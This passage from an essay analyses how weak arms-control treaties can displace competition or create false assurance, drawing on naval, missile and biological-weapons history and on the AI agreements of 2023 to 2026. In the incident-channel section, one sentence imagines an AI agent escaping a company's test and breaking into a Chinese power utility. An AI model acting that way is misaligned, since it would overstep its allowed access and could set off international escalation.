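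Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deep agreements are difficult. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each benefits from the other's cut, but in the short run it does better by keeping its own tariff high. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. The threat of two rounds without cooperation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. A cut of about 37% requires a threat to stop cooperating forever, and even that threat can't sustain a deeper cut. Governments that doubt they would punish one another for long will tend to agree on small cuts and then comply with them.

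A treaty can make competition worse only if it changes what states build or what they believe.

### Four ways to do harm

Displacement is the movement of competition from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. A limit frees money, factories and skilled people without ending the rivalry. Each government knows that its rival also has these resources to spare and may put them into something the agreement allows, so both do, partly out of fear of each other. A loophole in the wording can have a similar effect. Before the First World War, European powers banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead, which was technically allowed, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

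Displacement does not always leave states worse off. Suppose a state spends $30 billion a year on training larger AI models and $10 billion on tools for cyberattack. Its rival finds a dollar spent on cyberattack twice as threatening as a dollar spent on training. If each billion spent on training counts as one unit of threat, the total threat is 30 + (2 × 10) = 50 units. A treaty then stops the training of larger models, and the state must decide what to do with the $30 billion it saves each year.

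| Invented example | Training, $ billion | Cyberattack, $ billion | Threat to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| The state moves none of the savings | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| It moves half | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| It moves all | 0 | 40 | 80 |

The treaty makes the rival safer if the state moves less than half of its savings into cyberattack, and less safe if it moves more. If the two kinds of spending were equally threatening, the total threat would be 40 before the treaty and could not rise above 40 afterwards unless the state found new money. Displacement is therefore most dangerous when the activity the treaty leaves free is more threatening than the one it stops.

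False assurance arises when a government signs an agreement it has no good way to check, and its legislators and officials come to believe the danger is settled. They then spend less on the defences and intelligence that would have protected the country. A rival can cheat, or use what the agreement allows, and meet less resistance than it would have without a treaty. When the deceived government finds out, it may rearm in a hurry and distrust the next offer, even an honest one.

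An agreement can also put a heavier burden on states that comply than on those that don't. In some countries courts, journalists and legislators can hold a government to its promise, while in others officials can run a secret programme for years. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to AI arms control rests largely on this difference. A shallow agreement burdens honest states only slightly, but the burden grows if negotiators deepen the agreement without improving verification.

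Limits can also be most restrictive for a state that is already behind. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) warn that a regime that reduces access to AI technology without cutting it off completely can do more harm than good. A state with less computing power may take more risks to keep up and skip safety work it would otherwise have done.

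Finally, a weak agreement may reduce the pressure for a stronger one. Governments often negotiate because the public is alarmed. Once they sign an agreement, leaders can claim success and campaigners find it harder to hold the public's attention, even if the hardest questions remain open. The 1963 test ban, for instance, moved nuclear tests underground, where they no longer spread the fallout that had frightened people. Meanwhile, the armed services and companies that benefit from an exemption have a reason to defend it. Pressure is one of the few ways to move the least willing state, so without it the agreement can stay weak.

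Rivals that compete after signing a treaty might have competed just as hard, or harder, without it, so the treaty did not necessarily cause the competition.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a battleship race that Japan and Britain could not easily afford. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. In fiscal 1922 the navy took 32% of Japan's budget, compared with 12% in the United States and 9% in Britain.

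The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain about 500,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (Somogyi and Blanton 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The five powers scrapped many ships and agreed not to build new battleships for ten years. Cruisers, which were smaller, faster warships used for scouting and protecting trade, could not displace more than 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but each navy could build as many as it liked.

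The delegates had also tried to limit smaller ships, but France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against them. Fanning thinks the United States could have resolved this only by guaranteeing France's security, which it would not do. Underdal's law fits the episode well, except that here one state's reluctance spread to another.

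A cruiser race followed. By 1924 Japan had started building four 10,000-ton cruisers, Britain's naval staff had recommended 17, and the US Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers, had asked for 16. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular built ships of the unlimited types to make up for having fewer battleships. Navies also aimed for the size limit on each cruiser, because admirals did not want ships smaller than those their rivals could build.

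Some effort moved to aircraft carriers. The treaty capped these too, at 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan, but the powers had few carriers and so had plenty of room to build more. Each power could also convert two battleship or battlecruiser hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty thus helped move resources from battleships to the carriers that would soon replace them as the dominant naval weapon, although few people in 1922 could have known that.

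False assurance was strongest in the United States, where much of the public thought the conference had made further large naval spending unnecessary. A House subcommittee set out to cut the navy's budget by $100 million and its personnel from 100,000 to 65,000. Naval publicists responded by warning that other fleets were pulling ahead, and one told Congress that Britain had four times as many cruisers. By December 1924, less than three years after the conference ended, American opinion had shifted from complacency to alarm, and Congress authorised eight large cruisers but did not yet fund them.

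Several powers also cheated. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that Japan broke the rules systematically, that the United States missed most of the violations, and that domestic politics held it back from responding to those it did notice. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than announced. But the United States also exceeded the limits, with two carriers that weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit for converted ships was 33,000. Downs and colleagues also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty's limits had expired.

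The treaty made cruisers more important by halting battleship construction, but the powers already wanted cruisers and would probably have built them without it. American officers had admired Britain's 9,750-ton *Hawkins* class during the war, and in 1920 an admiral proposed ten American cruisers of 10,000 tons. Japan's building plan that year included twelve cruisers.

The treaty also stopped much of a battleship race, though it is unclear how much, because Congress might have refused to pay for all the battleships the US Navy wanted. The treaty probably made competition in cruisers worse but naval competition as a whole milder. Fanning repeats a description from the time, that the race slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot".

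### Missiles and missile defences

In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Interim Agreement limited launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences that could shoot such missiles down.

The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States was not building any more, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both could add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, if they retired older launchers. Downs and colleagues consider the agreement shallow because it mostly preserved the status quo and hardly restricted improvements to the missiles.

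The most important of those improvements allowed one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States had begun deploying such missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. By American estimates, the number of American strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,200 in 1979, and the number of Soviet warheads rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000, while the number of launchers changed far less.

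This shifted the competition into a more dangerous form. Jervis's example of a fairly stable standoff depended on each missile carrying only one warhead. A missile with several accurate warheads can threaten several silos, so both sides have reason to fear waiting to strike.

The United States was already deploying the new missiles two years before the Interim Agreement, so the agreement did not start this process. In 1970 American negotiators had proposed a ban on them, verified by inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and offered a ban on production that would have left it free to continue testing and catch up. Satellite images showed silos but not how many warheads a missile held, so the two sides limited launchers, which they could count. The freeze may have added some pressure to put more warheads on each missile, because neither side could expand its land-based force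 by digging more silos. But warhead numbers would almost certainly have grown without it, and the Soviet Union might have built more launchers as well.

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences far more comprehensively. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. It also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It barred both sides from getting round the limits by giving air-defence missiles the ability to intercept long-range missiles, and it restricted the large radars that a nationwide defence would need.

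| | Interim Agreement | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited** | Missile launchers | Interceptors, sites, radars and most substitutes |
| **Left free** | Warheads per missile, accuracy, bombers | Research and one small site (after 1974) |
| **Duration** | Five years | Unlimited, with a right to withdraw |
| **What followed** | Warheads multiplied | No nationwide defence while it lasted |

For 30 years neither party to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty built a nationwide defence, and the United States closed its only missile defence site in 1976. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the treaty deserves much credit. They argue that the defences of the time would have wasted a lot of money without changing the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew from the treaty once the technology began to look workable.

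They may be right about the military balance, but the ABM Treaty changed what the two governments planned to build. In 1969 Nixon had proposed a system that could grow to twelve sites. A government can also react to a defence that wouldn't work, because it can't be sure the defence will fail. American officials had justified missiles with several warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. The treaty weakened that justification, but the number of warheads kept growing because the Interim Agreement did not limit them. By closing off substitutes, the treaty kept the competition from shifting to other kinds of missile defence, but it did not prevent a shift to offensive weapons.

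### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

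Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why governments accepted such a weak arrangement. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts thought germ warfare would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. A ban would also make it harder for poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The signatories did not think they could verify the convention, but they signed because violations did not seem a critical threat.

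Within about two years the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a network of outwardly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons in secret. By some estimates, the programme employed up to 60,000 people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

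The burden of the Biological Weapons Convention was very unequal, because the United States had closed its programme while the Soviet Union expanded its own. But the convention didn't cause that difference. Nixon had given up the weapons more than two years before it opened for signature, so the United States would probably have gone without them anyway. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades, and advances in genetics gave it a new reason to continue. The convention did harm mainly by helping the Soviet Union hide its programme, since a country that had signed seemed less likely to be cheating and nobody had the right to inspect it.

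The lack of inspections also made it harder for the United States to prove that it had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. If Soviet leaders believed this too, fear may have helped drive the expansion. In that case, inspections might have reassured Moscow as well as exposed the Soviet programme, though Soviet leaders had long resisted foreign inspectors.

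Lamberth and Scharre count the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the successes of arms control. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress how flagrantly the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Both assessments are partly right. Most countries have never built a biological arsenal, and the ban gives them one more reason not to, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, one of the most powerful states to sign it. The United States could withstand this deception because its nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack. A similar treaty on AI would be much riskier if a secret programme could give one side a decisive advantage.

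### From a first step to a second

Defenders of weak agreements reply that they are often a necessary first step. Lamberth and Scharre observe that new arms agreements often build on earlier ones. The 1997 ban on landmines, for example, probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests that each successful treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union improved the odds of the next. Negotiators learn how to define and count what they want to limit, and governments discover which gaps cause trouble.

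The order of events doesn't prove that one treaty led to another, since better relations could produce both. SALT II, signed in 1979, went further than SALT I in limiting launchers. But Downs and colleagues calculate that it would have let each side increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Large reductions came only with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which cut launchers by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues doubt that even those cuts were as deep as they look, because they are usually compared with what the Soviet Union had been building under a political system that no longer existed. If the change of system explains the cuts, they are weak evidence that shallow agreements grow into deep ones.

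The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is a clearer example for the defenders, because it closed the gap left at Washington. The United States, Britain and Japan had failed to agree on cruiser limits in Geneva in 1927. The 1930 treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and limited light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan had wanted seven tons of heavy cruisers for every ten American tons, but the United States had offered six. The treaty kept the higher American total, but the United States agreed to delay its last three ships, so Japan had its seven-to-ten ratio until 1936.

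The three powers also agreed on limits for smaller ships without France, the least willing party. France would not limit its own without a promise of help if another country attacked it, and neither Britain nor the United States would give one. The three added an escalator clause, which let any of them build more if a country outside the limits built on a threatening scale. Downs and colleagues similarly suggest that a small group of states may be able to set and enforce deeper limits than a large one. This works only if the states left out can't undo the result, and in AI that would depend on how close they were to the leaders.

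The Washington treaty helped make the London treaty possible. It gave the powers a ratio to argue about and a way of measuring ships, and required them to hold another conference after eight years. Even the cruiser race helped, because it showed them what the gap in the treaty was costing. A navy can understate the weight of a 10,000-ton ship, but it cannot hide the ship for long. Competition that shifts into areas an agreement leaves open can therefore keep up the pressure for a stronger one, but hiding that competition removes the pressure.

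But the limits on heavy cruisers left another gap. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, navies responded by building light cruisers of similar size and fighting power, with smaller guns. The stricter treaty also caused more resentment. Much of the Japanese navy and press condemned it, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. Fanning thinks the resentment in Japan may have outweighed the treaty's benefits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would abandon the limits, and its delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936. The *Los Angeles Times* cheerily greeted the news with "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

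The London treaty may have hastened Japan's break with the other powers, but the effect of its ship ratios is hard to separate from those of the Depression and Japan's ambitions in China. An agreement can be a successful first step and still fail once a member wants something the limits would prevent.

### When a weak agreement is worth having

A weak agreement is most likely to do harm when states can easily switch to something more dangerous that it doesn't restrict. This was true of missiles with several warheads but mostly not of cruisers. It will often be true of AI, because developers can move chips and engineers between tasks much faster than a shipyard can switch from battleships to cruisers. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, might lead developers to put more computing power into running the models they already had, or into many smaller models. Whether the cap made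 the world safer would depend on whether these uses were less dangerous than the large training runs it prevented, and negotiators would need at least a rough answer before agreeing to it.

A weak agreement is also dangerous when a state relies on it for protection and cannot check whether others are complying. The United States could survive Soviet cheating on biological weapons because it kept another deterrent. A government that signed an unverified ban on using AI for cyberattacks should therefore keep working on its cyber defences, and tell its public that they are still needed despite the ban.

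Weak agreements are more likely to grow stronger when members can see what their rivals do in areas the agreement doesn't restrict, when the agreement sets a date for revising its limits, and when its essential members all want to avoid the cost of further competition. These conditions held for the naval powers in the 1920s but had largely disappeared by 1936, when Japan no longer wanted limits that kept its fleet smaller than the American and British ones.

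Some modest agreements carry little risk even if they never lead to anything more. Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposal that the United States and China notify each other of serious AI incidents would not cap any activity, so it would not shift competition elsewhere. It would do harm mainly if officials presented it as a solution to the race, or took a rival's silence as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

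## What the AI agreements of 2023 to 2026 require

Governments announced at least a dozen international agreements on AI between 2023 and late 2026. None of them caps the training of AI models or bans a weapon. Only one is a treaty, and it leaves out national defence. The rest are political statements, which a government can drop without breaking any law.

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What it asks | Checks |
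|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration** (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Study the risks of advanced AI together and keep meeting | None |
| **Political Declaration on military AI** (2023) | The United States and 57 others by late 2024; not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, senior oversight, a way to switch systems off | None; members meet to compare practices |
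| **Council of Europe convention** (2024) | Signed by the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others; not China or Russia | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | National oversight bodies; reports to the other members |
| **Biden–Xi statement** (November 2024) | The United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| **A Coruña summit text** (February 2026) | 35 countries; not the United States or China | Human oversight, risk assessments, testing, transparency | None |
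| **Incident channel** (September 2026) | The United States and China | Contact each other about AI incidents | None |
| **Shenzhen understanding** (November 2026) | The United States and China, by the American account | Human involvement in military decisions | None |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and did not invite Russia. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments that signed it were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop safety policies at home, which could differ from country to country. The declaration did not require governments to pass laws or companies to run tests, and it did not deal with armed forces.

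At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu, each promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. No other promise from these summits came as close to a limit on development, but each company set its own level. Governments agreed only to work on common thresholds, and China did not join them.

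About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned against too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program predicts roughly this result for a text that everyone was supposed to sign.

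### A treaty without armies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the convention must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the convention directly or address the risks another way.

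The convention exempts most of what a rival would fear. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. It also exempts most research on unreleased systems. A country could therefore comply fully while its army, intelligence services and most advanced laboratories competed as hard as before.

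China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Russia had left the Council in 2022. The United States signed under Biden but has not ratified, so the convention does not yet bind it. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 is similarly limited to non-military uses.

### What armies have promised

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Its members say they will review AI weapons for compliance with the laws of war, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of this was already American policy under the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, so the United States gave up very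 little. The February version also included a provision for states to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it from the November version.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), open to a wider group of countries. None of the texts is binding.

| REAIM summit | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
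|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 of about 96 attending | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Hague text called in general terms for the responsible use of military AI. The Seoul text was more specific and restored the principle of human control over nuclear decisions. The organisers at A Coruña wanted to turn such principles into action. According to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), countries that signed there affirmed the need for human oversight of military AI and committed to risk assessments, thorough testing and transparency about how they make decisions when using AI in conflicts. Support fell from about 64% of those attending in Seoul to 41% at A Coruña.

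Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have published its reasons for declining. The American refusal fits the strategy Defense Secretary Hegseth had issued the month before, which treated slowness as the greater danger. China had already declined the Seoul text, so its position may not have changed. Several delegates at A Coruña said tension between the United States and its European allies had made other countries hesitate. According to The Conversation, the American and Chinese refusals also discouraged others.

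The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because a less scrupulous enemy could exploit limits on their forces. The dilemma explains why a government might break a promise better than why it would refuse to make one. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state loses nothing by signing a text that nobody checks and then ignoring it. A government that still refuses must either expect signing to harm it, perhaps because its own courts, allies or voters would hold it to the text, or dislike such declarations in principle. Ukraine signed while fighting a war in which its survival depends partly on drones, so it can't have expected the commitment to restrict its army much.

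### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they told a group of officials to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's draft would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations.

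But the talks have not produced a treaty. In May 2026 The Conversation reported broad opposition to using lethal autonomous weapons, but no agreement on what they were. Governments feared that accepting a definition could restrict their own forces in battle. A definition can also be so narrow that states give up nothing by accepting a ban. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started, and few armies would want such weapons.

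The General Assembly can act without consensus. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. A majority in the Assembly could negotiate a treaty, as some governments and campaigners want, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

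### Washington and Beijing before Shenzhen

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) describes the results as modest. When the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (Geopolitechs) reports that the Americans afterwards called the talks "candid and constructive" and that the Chinese description was slightly warmer.

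In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was not a formal agreement, because neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought it wise to keep machines away from the launch decision, and they negotiated when and where to announce it. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022. China reveals much less about its nuclear procedures, so outsiders can't tell whether the statement changed anything there.

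The statement still gave a planner in Washington who feared that China might automate its launch decisions slightly less reason to consider doing the same. But it covers only the final decision to launch. It does not restrict AI that interprets radar warnings or suggests targets, and a false warning could mislead the person who makes that decision.

There were no more official talks for about two years, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds remarkable given the pace of AI development (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). MacCarthy and Schonander credit Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos, with reviving the talks. No Chinese institutions were among the first defenders to get access to the model.

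Trump visited Beijing the next month. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi also agreed to create a Board of Trade, but it was probably meant for less sensitive goods, with AI, advanced chips and military technology to be handled elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

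The September summit in Washington produced more detail. The American account announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI and has its next exchange due by November. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting was vaguer. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes it as saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. But both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

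Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and would neither restrain AI development in either country nor change the balance of power between them. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make accidental escalation less likely. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power utility, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. A message through the channel could give them another explanation, though they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

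Military channels between the United States and China show how such arrangements can fail. The two countries have held regular talks on maritime safety since 1998, but China cancelled a round in 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even so, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, takes the maritime talks as a model. It argues that dialogues between the two countries can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

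Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" if the agencies involved can't evaluate models and follow up on what they hear.

### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Reuters quotes three descriptions he gave of the agreement, which differ in scope. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

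Suppose a commander orders a day of strikes on 500 targets, and AI chooses the sequence and fires. Bessent's first description would require a person to take part in all 500 decisions, which goes further than current American policy, where a person does not have to approve each strike. Under the last description, the commander's original order might be enough, and the agreement would hardly change what either army does.

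Even the stricter version might achieve little. One officer approving 500 strikes in 24 hours without sleep would have less than three minutes for each. The Conversation warns that people who get used to an AI system tend to stop questioning it, which can reduce their oversight to a formality.

China's published account of the meeting contains no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions. It does say that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". A second English version from Xinhua has "security risks" instead of "safety risks", but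 this is probably only a difference in translation, since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | The two presidents agreed | Xi said the two countries should do it |
| **Subject** | AI in military decisions or operations | AI in general |
| **Requirement** | A human must be involved | AI must remain under human control |

The leaders did issue a joint text that day, but with Vladimir Putin and mostly on other subjects. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its main points as UN reform, more refined fuel, limits on international courts and the principle that nuclear war must never be fought. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the text promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made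 no commitments on arms control.

Xi may have agreed to more in private than Xinhua reported. China has called for human control of weapons since at least 2021, so he would have had little reason to object. Or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a military commitment. Either way, only one party has described the agreement, so it does little to bind the other. If China later automated a major military decision, Washington could accuse it of bad faith, and Beijing could reply that it had never made the promise.

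### Looking for harm

The United States and China have competed harder over AI since 2023, but there is no good evidence that these agreements contributed. The argument that they could have is based on a weak analogy with earlier arms control, since the naval and missile treaties, unlike the AI agreements, contained real limits.

Displacement occurs only when a limit on one activity pushes effort into another, as the halt to battleship building did in 1922. The agreements made in Bletchley, A Coruña and Shenzhen have not stopped any government from training a model or building a drone, so they have freed no resources for other uses. Armies are adding AI to intelligence and targeting, which Biden and Xi's 2024 nuclear statement does not restrict, but they were doing so before the statement. Displacement would become a serious concern if governments agreed on a cap.

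The Shenzhen understanding is the most likely source of false assurance. Bessent called it one of the trip's major achievements and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. A legislator who took this literally might think the danger of autonomous weapons had passed. But the administration has not acted as if it felt safer. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he defended limits on the chips China can buy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting.

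The agreements place unequal burdens on states. The 35 countries that signed at A Coruña promised tests and transparency that the three largest military powers did not, and their own parliaments may hold them to those promises. But armies already have good reasons to test weapons, and no signatory appears to have given up a weapon because of the agreement. A country that ratified the Council of Europe convention would take on heavier duties, though mostly outside military competition.

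The argument that the agreements reduced pressure on governments looks stronger on the surface. The first summit was called the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit, and the declarations focused less on catastrophic risk over time. A government that had signed them could claim to be cooperating without doing much. However, the change of American president and the hope of attracting investment explain the shift at least as well. Some pressure also remained in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman were asking the Security Council for shared rules.

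### Whether the steps are getting larger

The clearest progress from voluntary commitments to firmer rules came in domestic and EU law. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. That promise resembles what California required by law in 2025 and what the EU now asks of providers of the most capable models. The Seoul commitments may have made these rules easier to write and harder for companies to oppose, but the EU had begun work on its AI Act years earlier, and American states had their own reasons to act.

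Among governments, by contrast, support for the REAIM summit texts fell as they became more specific. The record between the United States and China is more encouraging, because in two years they went from a statement about nuclear weapons to an incident channel and perhaps a principle for all major military operations. But the nuclear statement did not keep official talks going, and apparently they restarted only after a frightening new model appeared. Another incident that frightens both governments may do more to bring about the next agreement than the last agreement did.

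Analysts disagree about what the new dialogue should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants it to produce agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes the two governments will define red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas premature. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and preventing misuse, with each country acting for its own reasons, whatever the other does. They think red lines might follow once the exchanges have built a minimum of trust.

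Neither side can be cheated under this approach, because neither gives anything up in return for a promise. For the same reason, it can't directly solve a security dilemma, where a government would accept a limit only if its rival did too. It could still help indirectly if Chinese and American experts showed each other convincing evidence that advanced models were hard to control. Both governments might then come to see racing as more dangerous and be willing to consider more restraint.

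## How rivals have checked each other's restraint

A government that would accept a limit on AI only if its rival kept the same limit needs a way to check that the rival is keeping it. Without such verification, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, countries might refuse even to regulate their own companies. Verification has sometimes worked between countries that deeply distrusted each other, but the state under inspection has to worry about what else the inspectors will see.

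### Why states turn inspectors away

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. Rivals could often save money and keep the same balance of power if they all armed less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. With enough access, inspectors would catch any cheating at once, so it would hardly matter whether the rival was greedy or only afraid.

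Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse this access because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state vulnerable (the transparency-security trade-off). An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns where the gates, radars and fuel tanks are.

In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking. The first state keeps a deal when

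δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more than being caught and punished. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose. S is the two states' combined savings from the deal, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and δ, which is slightly below 1, discounts the future.

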